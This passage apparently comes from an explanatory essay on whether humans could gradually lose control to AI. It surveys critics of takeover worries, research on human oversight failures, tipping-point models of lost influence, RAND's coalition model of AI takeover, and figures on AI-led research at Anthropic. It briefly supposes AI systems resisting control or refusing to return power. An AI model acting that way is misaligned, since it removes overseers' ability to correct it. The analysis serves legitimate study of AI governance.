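Dennett says each step "makes good local sense". Nobody sensible does long sums on paper or memorises train timetables. If IBM's Watson system became better at diagnosis than human experts, he argues, doctors would be morally obliged to use it, and any who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit. Watson disappointed in medicine, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. Dennett sees nothing wrong with such delegation as long as people don't delude themselves about the machines and maintain their own skills.

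In Dennett's scenario, people hand over decisions to machines that can't really make them, so in a sense nobody is making them any more. This resembles Kaczynski's drift argument, but Kaczynski assumed that machines would decide better than people, whereas Dennett fears that people will overestimate the machines' ability to decide. More competent machines would therefore lessen Dennett's worry but give people more reason to hand over decisions in the way Kaczynski described.

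The claim in Dennett's essay that AI systems couldn't think has aged badly. Philosophy Break also quotes him as saying that the task of reaching a singularity was "orders of magnitude larger and more difficult" than its cheerleaders claimed. "Clueless" is a poor description of systems that have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But his third step requires only that people trust a system to do more than it can. A system that can prove a theorem may still prescribe the wrong drug if nobody recorded the patient's allergy.

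### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much bolder claim about ability in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human-level general intelligence in a machine is mathematically impossible:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
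2. Nobody can model a system of this kind mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.
3. A machine could equal human intelligence only by running such a model.
4. So no machine will equal it.

They add that machines can't have a will and so can't will a takeover. This argument is close to Searle's, and the functional reply applies to both.

The second premise may well be true, because complex systems keep changing and data about their past behaviour can be a poor guide to what they will do next. The problem is the third premise. Engineers built aircraft that fly faster than any bird without modelling a bird's muscles, and an AI system that learns from human writing doesn't contain a model of the brains that produced it.

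Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines wouldn't master human conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book came out, and AI systems now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Defenders of the book can say, perhaps rightly, that this still isn't human intelligence, because people cope with completely new situations in ways that machines don't. But a proof of impossibility should let us predict which tasks will stay out of reach, and the predictions from this one seem to have been wrong. If the argument still holds when machines do original mathematics and write most of the code at AI companies, it's hard to see why it would rule out machines planning a war.

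### Where the human decisions went

Some critics doubt that machines ever act alone, however capable they are. David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is a myth. When a machine takes over a task, he says, human decisions move to other people, other places or earlier times. A Predator drone has no pilot on board, but it has a crew on the ground and analysts who study its video. On all six Moon landings, the commander chose not to make a fully automatic landing, though he still steered through the computer. And a design choice by someone who died years ago may determine what a machine does today.

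Driverless taxis challenge Mindell's scepticism about plans for cars that would do without a driver altogether, because they now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. But their operators still employ people in remote offices to advise cars that get stuck, so his questions about where the people are and what they are doing still apply.

However, it matters a great deal when people decide. A pharmacist at the bedside can respond to what she sees, but an engineer who set a dosing limit two years ago had to imagine the situations in which it would apply. With modern AI systems, people's decisions are further removed from what the machine does, since engineers choose the training data and the rewards but don't write the rules that result. If AI systems then design their successors, the last human decision may lie several generations back. Mindell could still truthfully say that people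 made that decision, just as a company's founders are responsible for what it does a century later, but that isn't enough to show that people are in control.

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman observes that people who otherwise disagree about AI mostly agree that it is a thing, and she questions that assumption. She argues that critics who warn about what "it" will do help AI's promoters, because they too treat a loose collection of techniques, companies and data centres as a single agent. She wants people to look at particular technologies, where they are and what they do.

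Her advice improves many sentences about handover. "AI decides who gets a hospital bed" might become "the hospital's managers bought a program that ranks patients, and the nurses follow the ranking", so that patients know whom to complain to. The advice works less well when one system is used in many places. If a single model writes software for banks, drafts ministers' briefings and sets drug doses, and one flaw affects all its copies, it is reasonable to treat it as one thing.

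A group of people and machines can also escape everyone's control together. According to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that large technical systems had long had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who sometimes disobeyed, and that automation had removed it. He called the result a "megamachine", made of bureaucracy as well as technology, which even its managers could no longer control. The megamachine needs no will of its own, and none of its computers needs to be especially clever. But it is hard to test whether the managers have lost control, because people who profit from a system often say they can't change it.

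### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known recent case against treating AI as a future ruler. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predicts that its effects will take decades to spread. Factories likewise took about forty years after the first electric power stations opened in the 1880s to reorganise around electric motors and become much more productive.

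Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a system's capability and its power. A program that calculates doses better than any doctor has no power over patients until someone connects it to the drug pumps. Before connecting it, a hospital can limit which pumps it may reach, install an automatic cut-off and monitor what it does, as engineers do with other dangerous equipment. The hospital can do all this without knowing whether the program has goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be commercially viable, and that systems will have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone gives them important ones. This is reassuring about incompetent systems, but less so about a system that does well in minor jobs because people can still remove it.

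Part of their case depends on limits to AI's abilities. They doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at forecasting events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, and thought that few fields resembled chess, where machines left humans far behind. Mathematics now looks like chess in this respect. Politics may still be different, because luck limits how well anyone can predict it.

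Their view has since become more conditional. Later in 2025, they explained that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system wouldn't be normal if it arrived and spread soon. So the two camps disagree more about when anyone will have a very capable AI than about what it would be like. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay a trust handoff inside a single AI company.

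### Ability and concepts

The objections mix claims about what machines can do with claims that would remain true, if they are true, however much machines could do.

| Critic | Claim about ability | Claim that more capable machines wouldn't refute |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel | None | A machine's intentions derive from people's |
| Searle | None | Without consciousness there are no real motives |
| Dennett | AI systems can't think | People trust machines with too much |
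| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines can't equal human intelligence | Machines have no will |
| Mindell | Robots work best with people involved | Every machine embodies human decisions |
| Suchman | None | "AI" is not a single agent |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Few fields are like chess | Systems have only the power that people let them have |

Progress in AI has weakened the claims in the middle column, particularly those of Dennett and of Landgrebe and Smith. It has barely affected those in the last column, which is a strength, but a claim that no machine could refute may be of little use in predicting what machines will do. The last entry is an exception, because a system that broke into other computers would refute it.

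Some claims are hard to classify. In 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that people would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. If he meant the ability to get things done, AI surpassed lizards long ago, at least at tasks outside the physical world. He may instead have meant that a machine would really want something, as a lizard wants a fly, and nobody knows how to check that.

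Whether a handover needs machines with purposes of their own depends on the kind of handover. People can become dependent on machines that have no purposes, as they have on the electricity grid. But a machine could overpower people only if it had purposes in the functional sense, meaning that it kept promoting an outcome while people tried to stop it and changed its methods when they changed theirs. It could do that without being conscious.

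Searle's question matters most where people would transfer a right to a machine. Suppose a country adopted the constitutional amendment that Alexander imagines, and an AI system became president. Presidents take an oath, owe duties to the public and can go to prison for breaking the law. If Searle is right, an AI president could sign bills and command the army, but it couldn't mean its oath, and voters could blame only its makers and themselves when something went wrong.

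## What happens to human oversight when work is delegated?

When a machine takes over work, a person usually supervises it, keeps the right to overrule it and takes the blame if something goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s in factories, cars, police forces and courts. If people can't supervise a single machine well, a promise to keep humans in charge of much more powerful systems is less reassuring than it seems.

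### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The best-known part of their report is a scale with ten levels of automation. The original table is three pages long, so later writers usually shorten it. Here is a short version, applied to a hospital's dosing system:

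| Level | What the computer does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A pharmacist works out the dose by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every permitted dose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three doses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends 5 mg |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if a person approves | The pump delivers 5 mg once a doctor signs |
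| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in time | The pump delivers 5 mg after two minutes unless a doctor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The doctor gets a message after each dose |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people if they ask | The doctor can look up the dose |
| 9 | Acts, and informs people if it decides to | The doctor hears only about doses that the system flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The doctor has no role |

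The main difference between levels 5 and 6 is that if the doctor does nothing, the patient gets no drug at level 5 but gets the dose the computer chose at level 6. A busy hospital might move to level 6 just to prevent missed doses.

The scale describes only the rules, and what people do can differ. A doctor who signs everything unread is officially at level 5, but the patients get the same doses as they would at level 7. A decision handoff could therefore happen while the official level stays at 5, because AI systems would be making the important decisions in practice.

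A single number is also a poor measure of how automated a machine is when the machine does several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

Suppose that in one hospital a computer reads the blood tests and predicts how each patient will respond to a drug, but a doctor chooses the dose. In a second hospital, the computer chooses the dose, but nurses take the readings and give the injections. The doctor makes the final decision but may know only what the system has measured and predicted. The nurses don't choose the dose, but they can see the patient and could withhold the injection. Both hospitals could claim that people are in control, and a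 critic could plausibly dispute either claim. Even if each of the four functions (measuring, predicting, choosing the dose and injecting it) had only three possible levels of automation, there would be 81 possible arrangements. It is therefore hard to say when even one machine took control, let alone when machines in general did.

Control can also pass back and forth. Sheridan, Verplank and a colleague distinguished *sharing* control, in which a person and a computer work on the same task at once, from *trading* it, in which one gives the task to the other. With an experimental system at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could store a program that made a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could take back control of the arm at any time by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. But the stick and the arm could by then be in different positions,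 which caused problems.

Later experiments on work such as air traffic control suggest that people adapt better to trading control with a computer when the computer gathers information or carries out actions than when it analyzes and makes decisions. If that is true more generally, analysis and decision-making, which AI systems have learned to do most recently, may be the hardest work for people to take back.

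### The ironies of automation

An operator who uses a mechanical arm every day can probably take back control of it without much trouble. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered operators who no longer get that practice. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators with the hardest parts of the job. The operators still have to do whatever the designers can't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

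Taking over from a machine is difficult because skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong when people need to take over, so they need more skill than usual.

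Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do this.

Monitoring a machine is hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

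Bainbridge's most important point for AI is that people who supervise a machine that makes better decisions than they do have "an impossible task". If a computer can consider more factors than a person, and do it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to check it.

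Bainbridge's argument is too pessimistic as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A nurse who couldn't have chosen a treatment may still see that the patient is recovering. People can also review decisions later, when they have more time. The argument is strongest where decisions come quickly and their results take years to appear.

She also mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Suppose a hospital stops teaching new pharmacists to calculate doses, and its present pharmacists are spread evenly over a forty-year career. Three-quarters of them will still be there after ten years, so the hospital may conclude that automation has done no harm, but all of them will have gone after forty.

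The same problem could arise in programming. Many of the engineers who now review AI-written code learned their trade by writing code themselves. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents do the job while a human monitors them and may step in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes similar jobs, held by a growing number of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

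Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Running it manually would have kept the operators in practice.

Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Designers could also make a computer decide slowly enough for people to follow, even if that is less efficient. Where a failure would happen too fast for anyone to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says people shouldn't build the plant.

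These remedies are sensible but expensive. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. A manager who wants to cut costs will find that hard to accept, especially after ten years without a failure.

### Taking the wheel at 130 kilometres an hour

Automated driving involves a literal handover of control. In a partly automated car, the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. At higher levels of automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car gives a signal called a takeover request.

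*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Only five used a real car, and almost all the rest used driving simulators. Each experiment began with the driver's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The experimenters measured the time from a takeover request, or from a dangerous event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

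Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, during which a car at 130 kilometres an hour would travel about 98 metres. Average times under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or about 25 to 715 metres at that speed. The slowest group may have been able to respond faster, but those drivers had a sixty-second countdown and probably saw no reason to hurry.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly:

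| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Effect on distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds longer | 49 metres more |
| The driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | 48 metres more |
| The driver's eyes were closed | 1.19 seconds longer | 43 metres more |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter | 36 metres less |
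| The warning is a sound, not only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter | 51 metres less |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain. The improvement on the second attempt suggests that even a little practice helps. But these drivers took over again in the same session or soon after it, and had good reason to expect another request. Someone who goes months without having to take over may respond more like these drivers did on their first attempt.

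A three-second warning may not be enough, even if drivers take over in 2.72 seconds on average. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers. The meta-analysis also measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds can still steer into an occupied lane.

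Researchers therefore recommend warnings much longer than the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged ten seconds adequate. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 253 metres in seven seconds and 361 metres in ten. Its software must therefore detect at least a quarter of a kilometre in advance that the driver will have to take over, which may be difficult in the unusual situations where the driver is needed most.

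Liang et al. (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, write that the meta-analysis found drivers took over more slowly but better when they had more time. However, the meta-analysis didn't measure the quality of takeovers. The support for better takeovers comes from an earlier review of eleven studies, so the claim is plausible but rests on much less evidence.

A driver can take over from a self-driving car for a difficult stretch of road and give control back afterwards. This may happen several times on one journey, and each transfer has an exact time. Whether people lose control of driving altogether depends on slower changes, such as drivers forgetting how to drive on ice or manufacturers removing the steering wheel. In this case, at least, those changes matter more than the individual transfers, although they are harder to date.

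### When the law requires a human

A government that uses an algorithm to help decide who gets bail or welfare often promises that an official will make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world that give rules or guidance on such oversight. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself.
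- Fourteen emphasise that officials must be free to use their own discretion.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that officials must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand it and must not depend on it.

Restricting "solely" automated decisions achieves little, because an agency can get round the rule by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. In many of the most controversial cases, such as sentencing, a human already makes the final decision, so the rule doesn't apply. Some laws also let people ask for human review after an automated decision. But people must know they have this right, and the harm may occur before anyone reads the request.

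The other approaches depend on officials using their discretion well, but Green concludes from earlier research that they usually don't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and scrutinise its output less. It can lead to *omission errors*, such as a nurse failing to act on a dangerous reading because no alarm sounded, and *commission errors*, such as a nurse giving the dose on the screen although the patient's chart shows an allergy.

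Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a plainly wrong match, in the first known American case of its kind.

Judges tend to make a different mistake. In several American jurisdictions, they often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. A judge might sometimes have good reasons to reject a recommendation, since an algorithm has little information about a particular defendant, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. Teaching officials to be more sceptical of algorithms might therefore improve the police officers' decisions but make the judges' decisions worse.

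Overseers can do more harm than good even if they catch most of the machine's errors. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of these errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 99,900 correct decisions, which creates 999 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 1,019. The review might still be worthwhile if the 80 errors would have killed people and the 999 only caused delays.

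Oversight does work in some cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. Child-welfare staff use the scores to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation Green cites found the staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. Perhaps they learn things from the details of a report that the score leaves out, but that alone can't be enough, since judges also know things their algorithms don't.

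Green's survey is better evidence about policies than about human abilities. He found its 41 documents by searching for recent laws and reading about known controversies, and ten of them concern two disputed sets of American risk assessments. His evidence about human abilities comes from other people's studies, mostly of older systems that produced a score or a simple recommendation. A current AI system can also explain its answer in fluent prose, which might help an official spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

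Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to publish a justification, including evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval. He doesn't want governments to solve the problem by removing the human. Under his proposal, the most important human decision would be whether to use the system at all. This is similar to keeping people *in command*, as a drugs committee might be even if no doctor checks each dose.

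### What Europe will require of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements than most of the policies in Green's survey. Under the human oversight rules in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must provide high-risk AI systems in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
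- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or bodies, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule might have prevented the arrest in Detroit, but if both officers had the same automation bias, the second would add much less protection than the first.

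These requirements address several of the problems that Bainbridge and Green describe, but enabling people to oversee a system doesn't ensure that they can do it well. Being aware of automation bias is an especially weak safeguard, because a driver who knows that phones are distracting may still miss a takeover request while using one.

Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the problem of defining effective oversight. A hospital could, for instance, insert some wrong doses into the system's recommendations and count how many its staff catch. But Bainbridge warned that people would stop trusting a system if someone artificially increased its failures, so the hospital would have to do this sparingly.

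Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union postponed it by amending the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and the courts. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, which would probably include a hospital's dosing system. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement arrangements caused the burden that led to the changes.

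A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Some hospitals could therefore keep using older dosing systems for many years without the new safeguards.

### From one driver to a whole society

All this is fairly good evidence that people can keep the right to overrule a machine while losing the ability to use that right well. It is much weaker evidence about whether machines could overpower people, because none of these machines tried to stop anyone from taking back control. A car that resisted its driver would pose a different problem, which a better warning sound wouldn't solve.

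A society has some advantages over a driver. It may have years to respond instead of seconds, and it can pay specialists to stay in practice even if most people lose the skill. For example, a country might keep a few hundred pharmacists who still calculate doses by hand, as a reserve.

In other ways, the driver's task is much easier. A driver gets a clear signal, has one vehicle to control and soon finds out whether the takeover worked. If AI systems ran much of the economy, people might not know when to take over, what to do first or how to judge the result. They also couldn't practise on a simulator as drivers do, because nobody has a good enough model of what would happen.

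As machines improve, human oversight might decline without anyone noticing. Suppose a dosing system's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Because reviewers now see errors so rarely, they catch only 30 per cent of them, down from 80 per cent. In every 100,000 doses, the number of errors that reach patients still falls from 20 to 7. Patients are safer, so the hospital has no obvious reason to worry. But if an update later introduced a new kind of error, the reviewers would probably miss most cases.

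The hospital's choice could still be right. Seven errors are better than 20, and a hospital that refused the better system to keep its reviewers alert would harm patients every year to protect them from something that might never happen. A few planted errors or regular practice might provide most of the benefit of keeping reviewers alert, with much less harm to patients.

Checking each decision may also distract people from a larger choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, in which someone knowingly confronts a life-changing decision, and *drifting*, in which inertia or circumstances carry them into a new life. In one of the paper's examples, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree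 was supposed to lead to.

Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns individuals and groups, and Ji does not measure how often this happens. But a country could come to depend on AI in much the way Kaczynski described, with officials approving each new use for good reasons and nobody ever asking voters whether they wanted that dependence.

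## Could anyone detect the threshold, or go back across it?

A country drifting into dependence on AI would want some warning before the drift became very hard to reverse. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such warnings in lakes and in the Earth's past. They use dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's present state determines how it changes next. The phrase "critical transition" comes from this theory and means a sudden shift from one stable state to another after conditions pass a threshold. A clear lake, for example, can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years with little visible change and then quickly turn murky. Feedback within the lake keeps it murky, so cutting the fertiliser back to its old level may not clear the water.

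Someone who forecasts a critical transition in human control by a certain date is therefore claiming that there are at least two stable arrangements, one in which people have a lot of influence and one in which they have little, and that some feedback holds each in place. Going back must also take more than undoing the last change. But a critical transition isn't necessarily permanent, since a murky lake may clear if the farms cut their fertiliser far enough.

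### A model with a threshold and one without

The simplest model of this kind has one equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is human influence, r is whatever supports it, such as employers' need for workers, and dx/dt is the rate at which influence changes. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real society. The zero point of x is arbitrary, so a negative x just means low influence.

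The x term represents the feedback. People with influence can use it to protect what they have, for example by voting for laws that safeguard their jobs, while people who have lost influence find it harder to resist the next loss. The −x³ term stops influence from rising or falling without limit.

With r = 0, influence can rest at either 1 or −1. Suppose it starts at 1 and its support, r, slowly weakens. Influence is still 0.63 when r reaches −0.38, but once r falls below about −0.385, the high state disappears and influence drops to about −1.16. (Setting dx/dt to zero gives r = x³ − x, whose minimum for positive x is about −0.385.) Returning r to 0 raises influence only to −1. To restore the high state, people have to raise r above about +0.385, well beyond the level that previously sustained it. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

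In a model without the feedback, dx/dt = r − x, influence settles at the level of support, r. If support halves, influence halves, and restoring the support restores all the influence. People could still end up with very little influence, but there would be no threshold to detect. A forecast of a critical transition would then be wrong, even if it correctly predicted a large loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback like that in the first equation: losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend elsewhere. This creates a threshold only if the feedback outweighs whatever counteracts it. If we replace x with a·x, where a is the net strength of the feedback, the threshold exists only when a is greater than zero. Jedlička's angry voters, who demand limits on AI when unemployment rises, would lower a, but nobody knows whether they would lower it enough to remove the threshold.

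*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a critical threshold for shared knowledge, which human influence may depend on. In its economic model, people need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. When people make the effort to learn for themselves, they also add to the shared stock. AI that gives good personal advice improves today's decisions but discourages that effort, according to the MIT Stone Center's summary. The threshold is a real tipping point, although it concerns knowledge rather than control.

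### Slowing down as a warning

In the model with a threshold, influence recovers from small shocks more and more slowly as the threshold approaches. The rate of recovery is 3x² − 1, where x is the level of influence in the high state.

| Support (r) | Influence in the high state | Rate of recovery | Time for a small shock to fade by 90 per cent | Sudden drop in influence that would tip the system |
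|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 12.1 | 0.11 |

If the unit of time is a year, people who once recovered from most of a small setback in about fourteen months would need twelve years to do so just before the threshold. By then the rate of recovery has fallen by nine-tenths but influence by little more than a third, so someone who watched only the level of influence might see no emergency. The last column also shows that a large shock can tip the system before it reaches the threshold, as the cyberattack does in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

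Scientists can't easily disturb a climate to see how fast it recovers, so they look for signs of slow recovery in its ordinary fluctuations. As recovery slows, the fluctuations become larger and each measurement looks more like the one before. In the model, assuming small random shocks, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 at r = 0 to 0.42 at r = −0.3 and 0.83 at r = −0.38.

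In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues found rising correlation before each of eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. In an experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored the lake next to it for comparison. They saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

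These results provide little evidence about how often false alarms occur. The climate study, for example, looked at periods that researchers already knew had ended in abrupt change. Suppose one period in a hundred ends in a collapse, and a signal appears before 80 per cent of collapses but also in 10 per cent of the other periods. Over 1,000 periods, the signal would give 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings would be right.

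The signals can also fail to appear before a transition. A large shock may tip a system that was far from its threshold, or conditions may change too fast for any slowing down to show. Researchers usually need a long record, and their results can depend on how they remove the underlying trend from it. They can learn where thresholds tend to be in lakes by comparing many of them, but there is only one world economy.

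Lenton (2011) points out that an early warning can mean knowing that an event could happen, judging that it is becoming more likely, or forecasting when it will happen. Forecasters of an AI handover can offer serious arguments that it could happen and some evidence that it is becoming more likely. Even if they could measure critical slowing down, they couldn't use it to forecast when the handover will happen, because a random shock can bring the change forward.

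A hospital could at least try a small version of the test by switching off its dosing system for one afternoon a year and recording how long the staff take to get back to calculating doses safely by hand. If this took an hour in one year and a whole day a few years later, the hospital would have good reason to worry. It would have to measure how quickly the staff recovered, not just the service, because a backup AI system might restore the service in seconds without showing whether the pharmacists could cope. Ten annual tests would also take ten years, which is a very long time in AI.

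### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They count *decisive coalitions*, which are groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

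A hypothetical hospital committee has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If an AI system replaces one member, only four of the ten consist entirely of people. If AI systems replace two members, only one does. If they replace three, none does, and the three AI members can decide any vote if they agree. The threshold is exactly the third replacement, and anyone with a list of members could find it.

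Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats *human disenfranchisement* and the gain of decision-making power by AI systems *AI enfranchisement*. Their remaining mechanism, *agenda control*, is harder to detect. Suppose people still hold all five seats, but an AI system chooses which three of twenty possible policies they see. The membership hasn't changed, but an analyst would have to count the system as part of every decisive coalition, because no policy can pass unless the system selects it. To do that, the analyst would first have to notice that the other seventeen policies existed.

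The model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and the paper treats this as the point of irreversibility. This differs from a tipping point like the one in the earlier equation, where influence collapses by itself once support falls below −0.385, whereas a committee with two AI members could stay that way for fifty years. A single human dictator would also meet the definition of the end state, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

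In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave this end state: the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. All three are plausible, but they are claims about politics, training and money, so counting coalitions can't establish them.

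Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If doctors used to reject 5 per cent of recommended doses and now reject 1 per cent, the system may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them. Decision time and the width of the system's authority are somewhat more informative. For example, a doctor who has four seconds for each dose isn't reviewing it, regardless of how good the system is.

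All these measures describe how much influence people have now, not their chance of keeping or recovering it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the two separately, using a score from 0 to 1 for effective human agency at a given time and a probability that people avoid losing it permanently under the conditions assumed. A country whose army has just seized power might have a low score but a good chance of recovery. Another country might score well while closing the last places where people learn to manage without AI. Moon and Boudreaux's most useful recommendation is therefore probably that organisations should test whether they could restore human decision-making.

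### What the AI companies measure

The best available figures are for AI research, especially at Anthropic. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) cites the company's estimate that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

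This large rise in half a year is good evidence of rapid delegation. But it doesn't show whether people could take the work back, and the average doesn't distinguish between very different tasks. A company whose staff still did 74 per cent of its research could be in serious trouble if the rest included monitoring its AI systems.

Claude also writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But authorship is a poor guide to who is in charge. A minister may read out speeches somebody else wrote and still decide what the government does. The figure also has little room left to rise, so it would barely change when people most wanted to know what was happening.

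Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median guess was that one of its models had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thinks even that is a bit high.

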